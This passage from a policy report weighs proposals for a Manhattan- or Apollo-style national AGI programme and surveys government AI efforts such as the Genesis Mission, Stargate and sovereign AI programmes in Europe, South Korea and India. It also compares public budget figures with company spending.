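The other was to have the defence secretary give AI equipment and services a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders. A supplier has to fill DX orders before all others. Suppose a company makes 100,000 AI chips a month and the government places a DX order for 60,000. The company must deliver those first, and its other customers compete for the remaining 40,000.

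The policy analyst Dean Ball examined the proposal in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. He pointed out that a DX rating would put the government first in line for chips, electrical transformers and even time in existing data centres, though it does not let the government seize private property. He thought this priority came close to command and control over whatever resources the programme needed.

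Neither measure involves secrecy or state ownership, so the programme might have looked less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. The commission did not say who would run it, what it would cost or when it should finish.

### The case for Apollo as the model

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat working at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, who had been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, replied in April 2025. They agreed that the United States needed a very large AGI programme but thought the Manhattan Project was a bad model for it.

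They gave two main reasons. The first was that people must trust AI before they will use it, and a secret military project would make them suspicious. They cited nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. The second was that a race to build data centres and power stations would favour China, which was planning 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

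Chessen and Martell wanted their programme to do seven things:

- spread the use of AI through education and help for small businesses
- develop civilian uses, such as health care and personalised teaching
- pay for research on approaches that companies neglect
- make AI safer and protect models from theft
- build a national collection of data
- expand electricity production
- reduce the risk of a dangerous confrontation with China

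Most of these aims are sensible, but together they do not make a programme like Apollo. NASA could drop anything that did not help it land on the Moon, whereas an official with seven aims has to decide how much money and attention each deserves. The American energy programmes of the 1970s had the same problem.

### The shared argument

The case for a national AGI programme usually has four premises, although not every supporter accepts all of them:

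1. A concentrated effort could produce AGI within a few years.
2. The first state to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage.
3. A rival state is already trying.
4. A state programme would be faster or safer than leaving the work to companies.

The comparison with companies depends on how a government would supervise or replace them, which is a question of its own. The other three premises can be judged separately.

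### Could a concentrated effort produce AGI soon?

Thórisson thinks nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to the well-tested theory of the atom that the Manhattan Project had. He compares an AGI programme to a Manhattan Project for alchemy in the 1100s, when people tried to make gold without knowing what matter was made of. In his view, neural networks are a crude imitation of neurons, took 70 years to become useful, and do nothing today that deserves to be called thinking. He predicted that a large programme would bring only a "linear and disappointing continuation" of the AI of 2024.

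That prediction looks poor two years later, even without a government programme. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had matched or bettered a human professional's work on 41% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test. The best AI agent had managed 2.5% a year earlier.

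Thórisson was therefore wrong that developers could make little or no progress without a theory. Engineers have often worked ahead of theory. They built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained in 1824 what limited their efficiency. Thórisson also objected that AI systems went straight from input to output, but many models now work through a problem in steps before they answer.

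His argument about planning is stronger. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the freelance projects, and its developers have no theory that predicts whether more compute will be enough to close the gap. Someone planning a programme with a fixed budget and deadline would need that prediction.

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that AGI had reached the runway. In late 2026 the evidence for them is mixed.

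| Sign | Why it matters | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed list of remaining problems | Managers can assign the work | No agreed list, and definitions of AGI still differ |
| A known relationship between resources and results | Planners can estimate what money will buy | Good for errors in predicting text, poor for particular abilities |
| Progress that depends on equipment | Money buys chips more reliably than ideas | Strong |
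| Several approaches to each obstacle | One failure does not stop the project | Fairly strong, since companies can enlarge models or let them reason for longer |
| Fast tests | Researchers can correct mistakes quickly | Strong for mathematics and software, weaker for long projects in the physical world |
| Changes in the behaviour of companies and governments | They may know something that outsiders don't | Strong for companies, which now spend far more |

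Company spending has changed the most. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year to spend, and Levin and Maas took this as evidence that AGI was not yet within reach. By 2026 four American companies were planning to spend $650 billion in a single year, according to figures Kyle Chan gave Congress. Much of this will pay for data centres that serve existing customers, but companies are still making an effort that Levin and Maas thought only governments could afford.

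This also weakens the case for a programme, because public money would now add less. Chessen and Martell put 0.4% of GDP at about $100 billion, or 15% of what those four companies planned to spend. A rough calculation shows how little that might achieve. A language model's error in predicting text falls slowly as its developers use more compute:

error = constant × compute^(−0.05)

The exponent of 0.05 is roughly what researchers at OpenAI measured in 2020. If the extra $100 billion bought 15% more compute, the error would fall by about 0.7%. If the companies had equal compute and pooled all of it to train one model, that model could have four times as much as any one company could provide, and its error would be about 7% lower. A small fall in error can bring useful new abilities, so these figures don't measure how much closer either step would bring AGI. But they suggest that combining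 the companies' computers would matter more than giving them another $100 billion.

Supporters could reply that the government should pay for research into the missing ideas rather than for more compute. That is a reasonable use of public money, and Canada helped to develop neural networks this way. But new ideas are the kind of progress that a concentrated effort is least able to schedule.

Governments have misjudged the timing before. Levin and Maas cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose managers wrongly believed in 1983 that they were on the runway. They add that even if nine sprints out of ten are premature, the tenth could succeed, so the possibility should be taken seriously. That justifies watching for signs that a sprint could succeed, but it is weak grounds for funding the premature ones.

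### Would the first state to get AGI keep its advantage?

Levin and Maas gave two reasons to expect a large advantage from AGI. Computers already work faster and remember more than people, so a machine that matched human understanding would surpass people at many tasks from the start. It might also design a better version of itself, which could design a better one still. They thought this could mean "geopolitical dominance" for the first country to have AGI.

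Chessen and Martell call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, so they think the country that applies it best will gain more than the one that invents it. Ball argues similarly in Hyperdimensional that although every modern army depends on electricity and computers, a "Manhattan Project for electricity" would have been an odd way to obtain them.

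Even the atomic bomb gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The American lead in AI is much shorter, since the best Chinese models trail by months.

The best reply is that AI, unlike a bomb, can speed up the research that improves it, but this may not make a lead last any longer. Suppose American developers are six months ahead when their AI becomes good enough to double the speed of research. By the time Chinese developers reach the same point, the Americans have made another year's worth of progress at the old speed, so the gap in ability has doubled. But the Chinese now also work at double speed, so they are still six months behind. If research kept accelerating, the gap in ability would keep growing, but the delay would remain six months for as long as the Chinese followed the same path.

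A lead would last only if something kept the other country from catching up. The leader might use its advantage to sabotage its rival's laboratories, for example, or the rival might be unable to get enough chips. But the rival could catch up faster by copying, as Chinese developers do when they train models on the outputs of American ones.

Even a six-month lead could matter enormously in a war or if the leading country acted quickly, so governments have reason to worry about falling behind. But supporters of a national programme have not shown that building AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

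### Was China already trying?

Jacob Helberg, one of the 12 commissioners, told Reuters in 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's report contained much evidence that China took AI seriously, and The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* lists some of it. China had published about 575,000 research articles on AI, compared with America's 359,000, had started more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, and planned to use AI throughout its armed forces.

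None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. As far as Ball could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared only in the recommendation itself, although the report ran to roughly 800 pages and had a detailed chapter on competition in technology. He suspected that some commissioners had inserted the proposal to see how people would react. His suspicion was strengthened by the odd wording in early copies, in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The official text uses "surpass".

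The commission usually takes more care over evidence than it did with its AGI proposal, which was its most expensive idea of the year and had almost no published support. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Leland Miller said its staff often objected when they thought the evidence did not support a claim.

The commission may have had evidence it could not publish, since it received classified briefings and can send Congress a classified annex. That possibility makes it harder to conclude that the commission was wrong, but it gives the public no reason to think it was right.

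Later evidence has given the commission's case little support. The public record shows no central Chinese project to build AGI, although China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to reach it. That same month, a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described a threat that an American AGI programme would do little to address. It argued that Chinese factories that use open AI models generate valuable industrial data, so China could gain an advantage even if the United States succeeded in limiting its computing power.

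A belief that a rival is trying to build the same technology can drive a programme even when the belief is wrong. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, but Germany was nowhere near having one when the project ended. If China is not trying to build AGI, the main reason to accept the waste and danger of a rushed programme disappears, and starting one might persuade China to do the same.

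### AGI and the four features of the bomb and Moon projects

The Manhattan Project and Apollo shared four features, which AGI has only in part.

A national programme needs a goal that outsiders can check, but the commission set two different standards for AGI. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", then added that it would surpass the best human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard years before the second, which is closer to superintelligence. In practice, nobody could test a system on every task. A government could choose a fixed set of tests instead, but its contractors might then build a system that passed them and was still poor at other work. Japan's Fifth Generation engineers, for example, met their target for logical inferences but produced computers that few people wanted.

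**Known basic science.** The basic science needed for AGI is better understood than it was for the AI programmes of the 1980s, but less well than it was for the Moon landing. Developers have a method that keeps producing better models, which the managers of Strategic Computing lacked. But they have no finding that AGI can be built without a breakthrough, as George Low had for a Moon landing in 1961.

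AGI differs most from both projects in who pays for it. The government was the only customer for those projects, whereas AI companies have many customers and investors. The commission's proposal would have made the government one more large buyer, though with priority over the others.

Many American officials worry about losing to China, but others think haste is the greater danger. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for more government oversight, while President Trump resisted it. By contrast, in 1942 the people building and funding the atomic bomb agreed that they had to hurry.

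The success of the Manhattan Project and Apollo is therefore weak evidence that an AGI programme would succeed. A government could make its programme more like those projects by choosing a goal much narrower than AGI, such as a data centre that foreign spies cannot break into. Inspectors could test its security, and engineers already know how to build most of it.

### What Congress did with the recommendation

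Congress has not created the programme. It does not act on many of the commission's recommendations, according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some do become policy. The recommendation listed after AGI in 2024 was to end duty-free imports of parcels worth less than $800, and President Trump suspended that exemption in 2025.

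The closest thing to a response on AGI was the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025 to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Defense Department. Congress included a similar committee in its annual defence policy law under a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The law took effect on 18 December 2025 and gave the department until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

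The committee's job is to study and plan, not to build anything. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its tasks in the bill's final draft. The deputy defence secretary and the second-highest military officer lead the committee. Its members must examine which technologies might lead to AGI, how the armed forces could use such systems and how people could override them. They must also estimate what resources this would require.

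Congress also told the committee to assess any attempt by America's adversaries to develop AGI. The commission had taken such an attempt for granted a year earlier. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027.

The commission has since turned to other subjects. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a new government body to enforce export controls and sanctions. That year the commission also wanted a large national effort in quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the commission justified this in familiar terms, warning that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy.

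In November 2026 the commission made 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises those on AI, and none of them is for a programme to build AGI. The commission wanted independent security checks before operators of critical infrastructure use Chinese open models. It also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to prove that sales to China would not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

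Some members of Congress now want to ban the kind of AI that, in 2024, the commission wanted the government to build. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The ban would cover the system the commission wanted because the bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Cappelletti reports that several employees of AI companies supported the bill, but that it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

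## What have governments set up since 2024?

Since 2024 governments have mostly set up programmes to apply AI, build data centres or pay for national language models. The main programme in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It is not an attempt to build AGI, and Congress has not created the AGI programme that its China commission recommended in 2024. Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan that President Trump presented at the White House in January 2025, is a private investment. The European Union, South Korea and India have chosen to spend public money on sovereign AI, meaning models, data centres or chips under their own jurisdiction.

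### What the Genesis Mission is for

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) instead names the Apollo programme as the inspiration.

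On the same day, the Department of Energy (2025) said it aimed to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. That would take growth of about 7% a year. The executive order doesn't include this target or define scientific productivity, which is hard to measure. Counting papers would be misleading, for example, because AI can help scientists write more papers without discovering more.

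The practical work consists of "national science and technology challenges". The order called for at least 20. The department started with 26 and now has 33, on subjects including fusion power, water supplies and the clean-up of nuclear sites. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies.

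*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the American think tank IFP, objects that the mission has 26 challenges, while the Manhattan Project had one goal. IFP wanted the Department of Energy to choose a handful of the challenges and promise results that Congress could check. A few challenges already had such targets, including one to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

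The Genesis Mission has so many goals that it is hard to tell whether it has succeeded as a whole, as IFP points out, but this doesn't necessarily make its research less useful. The mission is more like Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, which also spread its money across many technologies and produced lasting benefits, than like the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

### Is it trying to build AGI?

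No, the order defines the mission as accelerating "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". It also promises faster AI development, and the department will train some new models. But these are mainly scientific foundation models, which learn from large amounts of data in a field such as chemistry. Researchers then adapt them to particular problems. A model that predicts how a new alloy behaves doesn't need to match people at other intellectual tasks.

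The department has made this less clear by changing its terms. Its July 2026 press release on the first projects described them as AI. By October the department was writing about "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", and it now calls one of its machines an "SI supercomputer".

On 29 September, Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order covers official websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

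AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than the best human experts, which does not yet exist. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Readers can take "Super Intelligence" in the Genesis Mission's documents to mean "AI".

### The shared platform

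The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories own supercomputers, particle accelerators and decades of experimental data. The mission is supposed to connect these through an "American Science and Security Platform", which would also give researchers AI models, software agents and access to automated laboratories. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of steps by itself, such as running a simulation and then choosing the next one.

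Suppose that a team wants an enzyme that breaks down a pollutant. On a complete version of the platform, the work might go like this:

1. An agent searches existing data and proposes 10,000 candidate enzymes.
2. A scientific model on a supercomputer predicts how well each would work.
3. A robotic laboratory makes and tests the best 50.
4. The results go back into the data, so the model makes better predictions in the next round.

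The order asked the department to try to show a first working version, on at least one challenge, within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. In July the department promised the first research teams access to the platform, including agents, companies' models and computing time.

The government's data may be its most valuable contribution. IFP's example is the Protein Data Bank, which began as a collection of protein structures at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Google DeepMind later used that data to train AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. But much of the laboratories' data is not yet in a form that AI can use. Gil said that fixing this would still take a huge amount of effort (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

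IFP also warned that building a platform for all scientists is a different project from solving particular problems. A team working on nuclear clean-up mainly needs records and experts from the sites concerned, while a general platform needs common software and data formats at every laboratory. IFP advised the department to decide which mattered more, especially if it got no extra money.

### What the AI companies do

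The mission depends heavily on companies, which are ahead of the government in AI and have far more computing power. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, had signed agreements with the department by the time IFP published its analysis. Companies and other organisations can also join a consortium, whose members contribute computing power, access to their models or technical help and in return benefit from the department's data, expertise and equipment. The consortium grew from about 40 members in July 2026 to around 70 in November.

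By November these partners had promised $2.5 billion, three times the July figure. Much of this is not cash. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that Google offered $40 million in cloud computing credits and AI tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. Such contributions are useful to scientists, but their dollar value depends on prices the companies set, and supplying them may cost the companies much less.

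Companies are also helping to build the computers. The Department of Energy (2026) lists AMD as its partner for the Lux computer, and Oracle and Nvidia as its partners for Equinox and Solstice. Lux is at Oak Ridge, a former Manhattan Project site.

The arrangement could help companies more than public science. IFP thinks it will work well if government scientists learn from the companies and can use their resources, but not if the department just hands over money, data and expertise. The order requires the department to set rules on who owns inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI, and these rules will largely determine how much the public gets back.

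### How the department chose the projects

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research on 21 challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Phase I awards were for teams starting out. Phase II awards were for larger teams, which had to combine a national laboratory, a company and a university or other non-profit organisation. NJIT's *The Genesis Mission* gives 17 December 2026 as the deadline for Phase I teams to apply to move up to Phase II.

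The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes the 278 projects that passed the department's merit review in July, about one in 18 submissions. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and other non-profit organisations 4. In all, 157 companies took part as partners. The largest award, $60 million over three years, was about a fifth of the total funding and was for using AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

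The selection therefore combined direction by officials, who chose the subjects, with ordinary research funding, in which scientists propose the projects. The universities' large share contrasts with a plan Kratsios published on the same day to shift federal research money away from universities and towards individual scientists (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

On 8 October the department announced 12 more Phase II projects, worth $159 million, and six in Phase I. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes some of them:

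- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion device and use it to plan operations.
- The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that AI can learn from it.
- Fermilab, a national laboratory for particle physics, will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

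The department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers, a graduate fellowship programme and an effort to develop better quantum computers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Quantum computing is a different technology from AI, so including it made the mission's purpose even broader.

### Results after one year

The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) marks the mission's first anniversary. The main milestones it reports are 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion from partners, participation by 20 federal agencies and the start of the Lux supercomputer in less than a year.

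Bringing a supercomputer online that quickly is an achievement. The other milestones measure how much work has begun rather than scientific discoveries, which is expected because the department selected most of the teams only in July. One project, for example, aims to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid within 24 hours, but that is still a plan.

The order requires a yearly report to the president on measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes. A useful report would also compare the Genesis teams with similar teams whose proposals narrowly missed an award. The department could do this fairly easily, because it turned down thousands of proposals and knows how reviewers rated them.

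### How much of the money is new?

No single figure covers the mission's budget. The amounts below overlap and cover different periods, so they can't be added together.

| Source | Amount | New or redirected? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 budget law | $265 million | New: $150 million for civilian science and $115 million for the nuclear security agency |
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Mostly from the department's regular budget |
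| Call for projects, March 2026 | $293 million | Mostly from the department's regular budget |
| Commitments by federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Drawn from the agencies' budgets |
| Companies and other partners | $2.5 billion | New to the government, but partly in services rather than cash |

The $5 billion attracted the most attention. AIP reports that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, while NASA estimated its share at more than $100 million over a few years. Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about a twentieth of the annual cost today of an effort on the scale of Apollo at its peak.

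The White House also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum technology office in the Department of Energy to support the mission. Both chambers rejected the request. In November a Senate committee proposed spending no more than about $468 million on related work in three of the department's offices. By late November Congress had not agreed on a budget for 2027, and the department was operating on temporary funding that ran until 11 December.

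Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission and that it could not reach its intended scale without Congress. He described it as a ten-year effort, but Trump created the mission by executive order, so a later president could cancel it the same way. A similar programme under the Biden administration never got past the planning stage.

### Did other research lose money?

Some scientists say the Genesis Mission is taking money from their fields. Almeida (2026) reported in April that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories had been told to expect budget cuts of about a third, although Congress had kept the department's science funding roughly steady. According to this account, officials moved the money to the mission. Almeida was writing for a company that sells services to grant applicants, so the figure needs better evidence. Gil disputed such reports in an interview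 with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The general concern has better support than the figure for nuclear physics. If the department's budget stays the same and it spends $300 million on new AI projects, it has $300 million less for everything else. But IFP notes that many of the challenges grew out of the laboratories' existing work. Where officials only renamed an existing project, no other project lost funding, and the mission added no research. A full answer would require comparing the department's spending by field before and after November 2025, with the renamed projects counted separately.

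The wider budget has intensified the dispute. In July Kratsios told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that committee members also asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants at the foundation. A field that AI cannot yet help much, perhaps because it has little data, could therefore lose funding even if its research is good.

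### Stargate

Stargate is a commercial venture, not a government programme, although Trump presented it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. OpenAI described it as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI's use. The first investors were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

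The American government did not invest in the project or set its technical goals, and it does not own the data centres. But Trump promised to use emergency powers to make it easier to supply the sites with electricity. The $500 billion was the amount the companies intended to invest, not money they already had. In September 2025 they announced five more sites, which they said brought planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years.

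Stargate is better described as a very large commercial project with political support than as a national AI programme, because it lacks the public budget and central planning that define one.

### Sovereign AI in Europe, South Korea and India

Governments outside the United States and China worry that their companies and public services will depend on foreign AI. A foreign supplier could raise prices, or its government could cut off access. These governments can't match the spending of the largest AI companies, so each has chosen a part of the problem to work on.

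The European Union has concentrated on computing power. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to raise €20 billion in public and private investment for four or five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. By June 2025 it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, covering sites in 16 member states. In January 2026 the member states approved the legal changes needed to support the sites. The gigafactories would put computing power under European law, but American companies would probably still design most of their chips.

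In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to compete to develop national language models. Press reports put the budget at about 530 billion won, or $390 million. The government supplies chips, data and help with hiring. It planned to eliminate teams at intervals until two remained, and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. This target is easier to check than the aim of the Genesis Mission, but it gets harder to reach whenever the leading models improve.

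The first round, in January 2026, showed that a sovereign model is hard to define. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the country's strongest AI developers, because part of its model came from Alibaba's Qwen. It also eliminated NC AI, then added another start-up, Motif Technologies, to the three remaining teams. The rule against foreign components encourages Korean companies to learn how to build a whole model, but it also makes them redo work that others have published.

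India has spread its money more widely. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest share subsidises computing power that researchers and start-ups rent from private cloud companies. The mission also supports datasets, skills training and language models. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a model for Indian languages, and Sarvam presented two models in February 2026. Global companies have less reason to serve speakers of smaller Indian languages, so public money may make more difference there than in competing to build the most capable model.

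### Goals, money and ownership

| Programme | Goal | Public money | Who builds | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Double the productivity of American science in ten years | More than $5 billion committed, mostly from existing budgets | National laboratories, universities and companies | The government owns the laboratories; agreements decide who owns inventions |
| Stargate | Data centres for OpenAI | No federal investment in the founding plan | OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and partners | Private companies and investors |
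| EU gigafactories | Large AI data centres in Europe | Part of a planned €20 billion | Groups of companies and public bodies | Shared between public and private investors |
| South Korea's model contest | Korean models close to the world's best | About 530 billion won | Competing companies | The companies |
| IndiaAI Mission | Affordable computing power and Indian models | 103.7 billion rupees over five years | Cloud companies, start-ups and universities | Cloud companies own the chips; developers own the models |

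## Could a government take the lead from the AI companies?

The US government could afford an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are each investing more than that in 2026. To overtake the frontier companies, the government would need their chips, their staff and their unpublished methods. It has strong legal powers over the chips, but it cannot make researchers stay in their jobs. The main arguments for merging the companies' work into one national project are security and safety. The main argument against it is that it would give a few people too much power.

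### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy now

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years. The same share of 2025 GDP, roughly $31 trillion, would be about $124 billion a year. It is probably closer to $130 billion now. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows GDP growing at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation.

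*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects four large technology companies' plans for capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting things such as buildings and computers.

| Annual spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| 0.4% of American GDP | $124 billion |
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion |
| Google, 2026 | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion |
| The four companies together | $720–740 billion |

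The four companies are therefore spending almost six times what a new Manhattan Project would cost, and Fitzgerald thinks their spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

Not all of this spending is for AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending, and much of the rest went on things like warehouses. Companies also use many of their AI chips to serve customers. A government that only wanted to train one very capable model could do without those chips, so the gap is somewhat smaller than the totals suggest.

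Private spending could also fall. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they invested more cash than their businesses brought in. If investors became unwilling to fund this spending, a government with steady funding could hire staff and buy data centres more cheaply. But at 2026 levels of spending, it would be only one of several large buyers.

### Epoch AI's estimate

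In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the largest training run an American national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They wrote the paper for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In their scenario, the government starts the project and pools the private sector's AI computers under it.

They assumed a budget of $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP. This is double the share in the table because they counted all of NASA's spending at the time of Apollo, not just the Moon programme. Their main calculation goes like this:

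1. The project spends its budget for three years, with 80% of the money going on hardware.
2. In the first year, each dollar buys enough Nvidia H100 chips to perform 22 billion operations per second. This improves by 30% a year.
3. The project uses all the chips to train one model for 100 days. They run at 40% of their theoretical speed, but simpler arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

The answer is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho also estimated it by projecting Nvidia's sales in the United States, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two. It was about 500 times the largest training run at the time and 10,000 times the one for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023.

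The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But energy companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project priority. Berg and Ho therefore expected the supply of chips to limit the project more than electricity would.

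Much of the gain would come from pooling existing computers. Berg and Ho calculated that, even without extra power, consolidation would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, or about a year of normal growth. They also listed reasons their estimate might be too high. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and a sudden rise in demand would push up prices. Engineers have to test their methods on intermediate models before they attempt a very large one, and extra money does little to shorten this process.

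The date in the estimate is no longer realistic, because nobody has started the project. A three-year programme that began now would finish at the end of 2029. Epoch AI earlier found that ordinary growth could allow a training run of about that size by the end of the decade, so the government might gain little time.

Company spending has grown, too. Berg and Ho projected that American AI hardware would cost about $230 billion a year, so their project's budget could buy most of it. The combined capital spending of four companies is now three times that $230 billion.

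### Do chips matter more than ideas?

Developers can make a better model by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the second method, usually called algorithmic progress, as using better algorithms or data to reach a given level of ability with less compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish said on the same day that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Berg and Ho's national project could train a model with 2,000 times that number.

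Better methods can cancel out a large advantage in chips. If a government project had five times as much compute as a company, but the company could train an equally good model with a fifth of the compute, neither would be ahead. The government would need to hire people who knew the company's methods, and those methods would soon be out of date. The Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

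Anthropic may not be typical. McCandlish thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although they keep their figures secret. He also said that compute was still important to AI research.

Researchers disagree about how much new ideas depend on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and concludes that researchers could have made half of them with only eight H100 chips. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that the ideas that need a lot of compute have often brought the largest gains.

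*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts might make a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A laboratory that tested it only on the small run might wrongly discard it. A government project would therefore need both good researchers and enough chips for them to test their ideas at full size.

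This also weakens one comparison with the atomic bomb. A reader replying to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that AI has a "choke-point" like uranium enrichment, a difficult step that a state can monitor. In AI, this step would be training on a giant cluster. The comparison holds for the largest training runs, but less well if companies can build frontier models with much smaller ones.

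### The government's legal powers

| Means | What the government would get | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Models or services built to its requirements | Ordinary purchasing powers and money from Congress | Companies can refuse |
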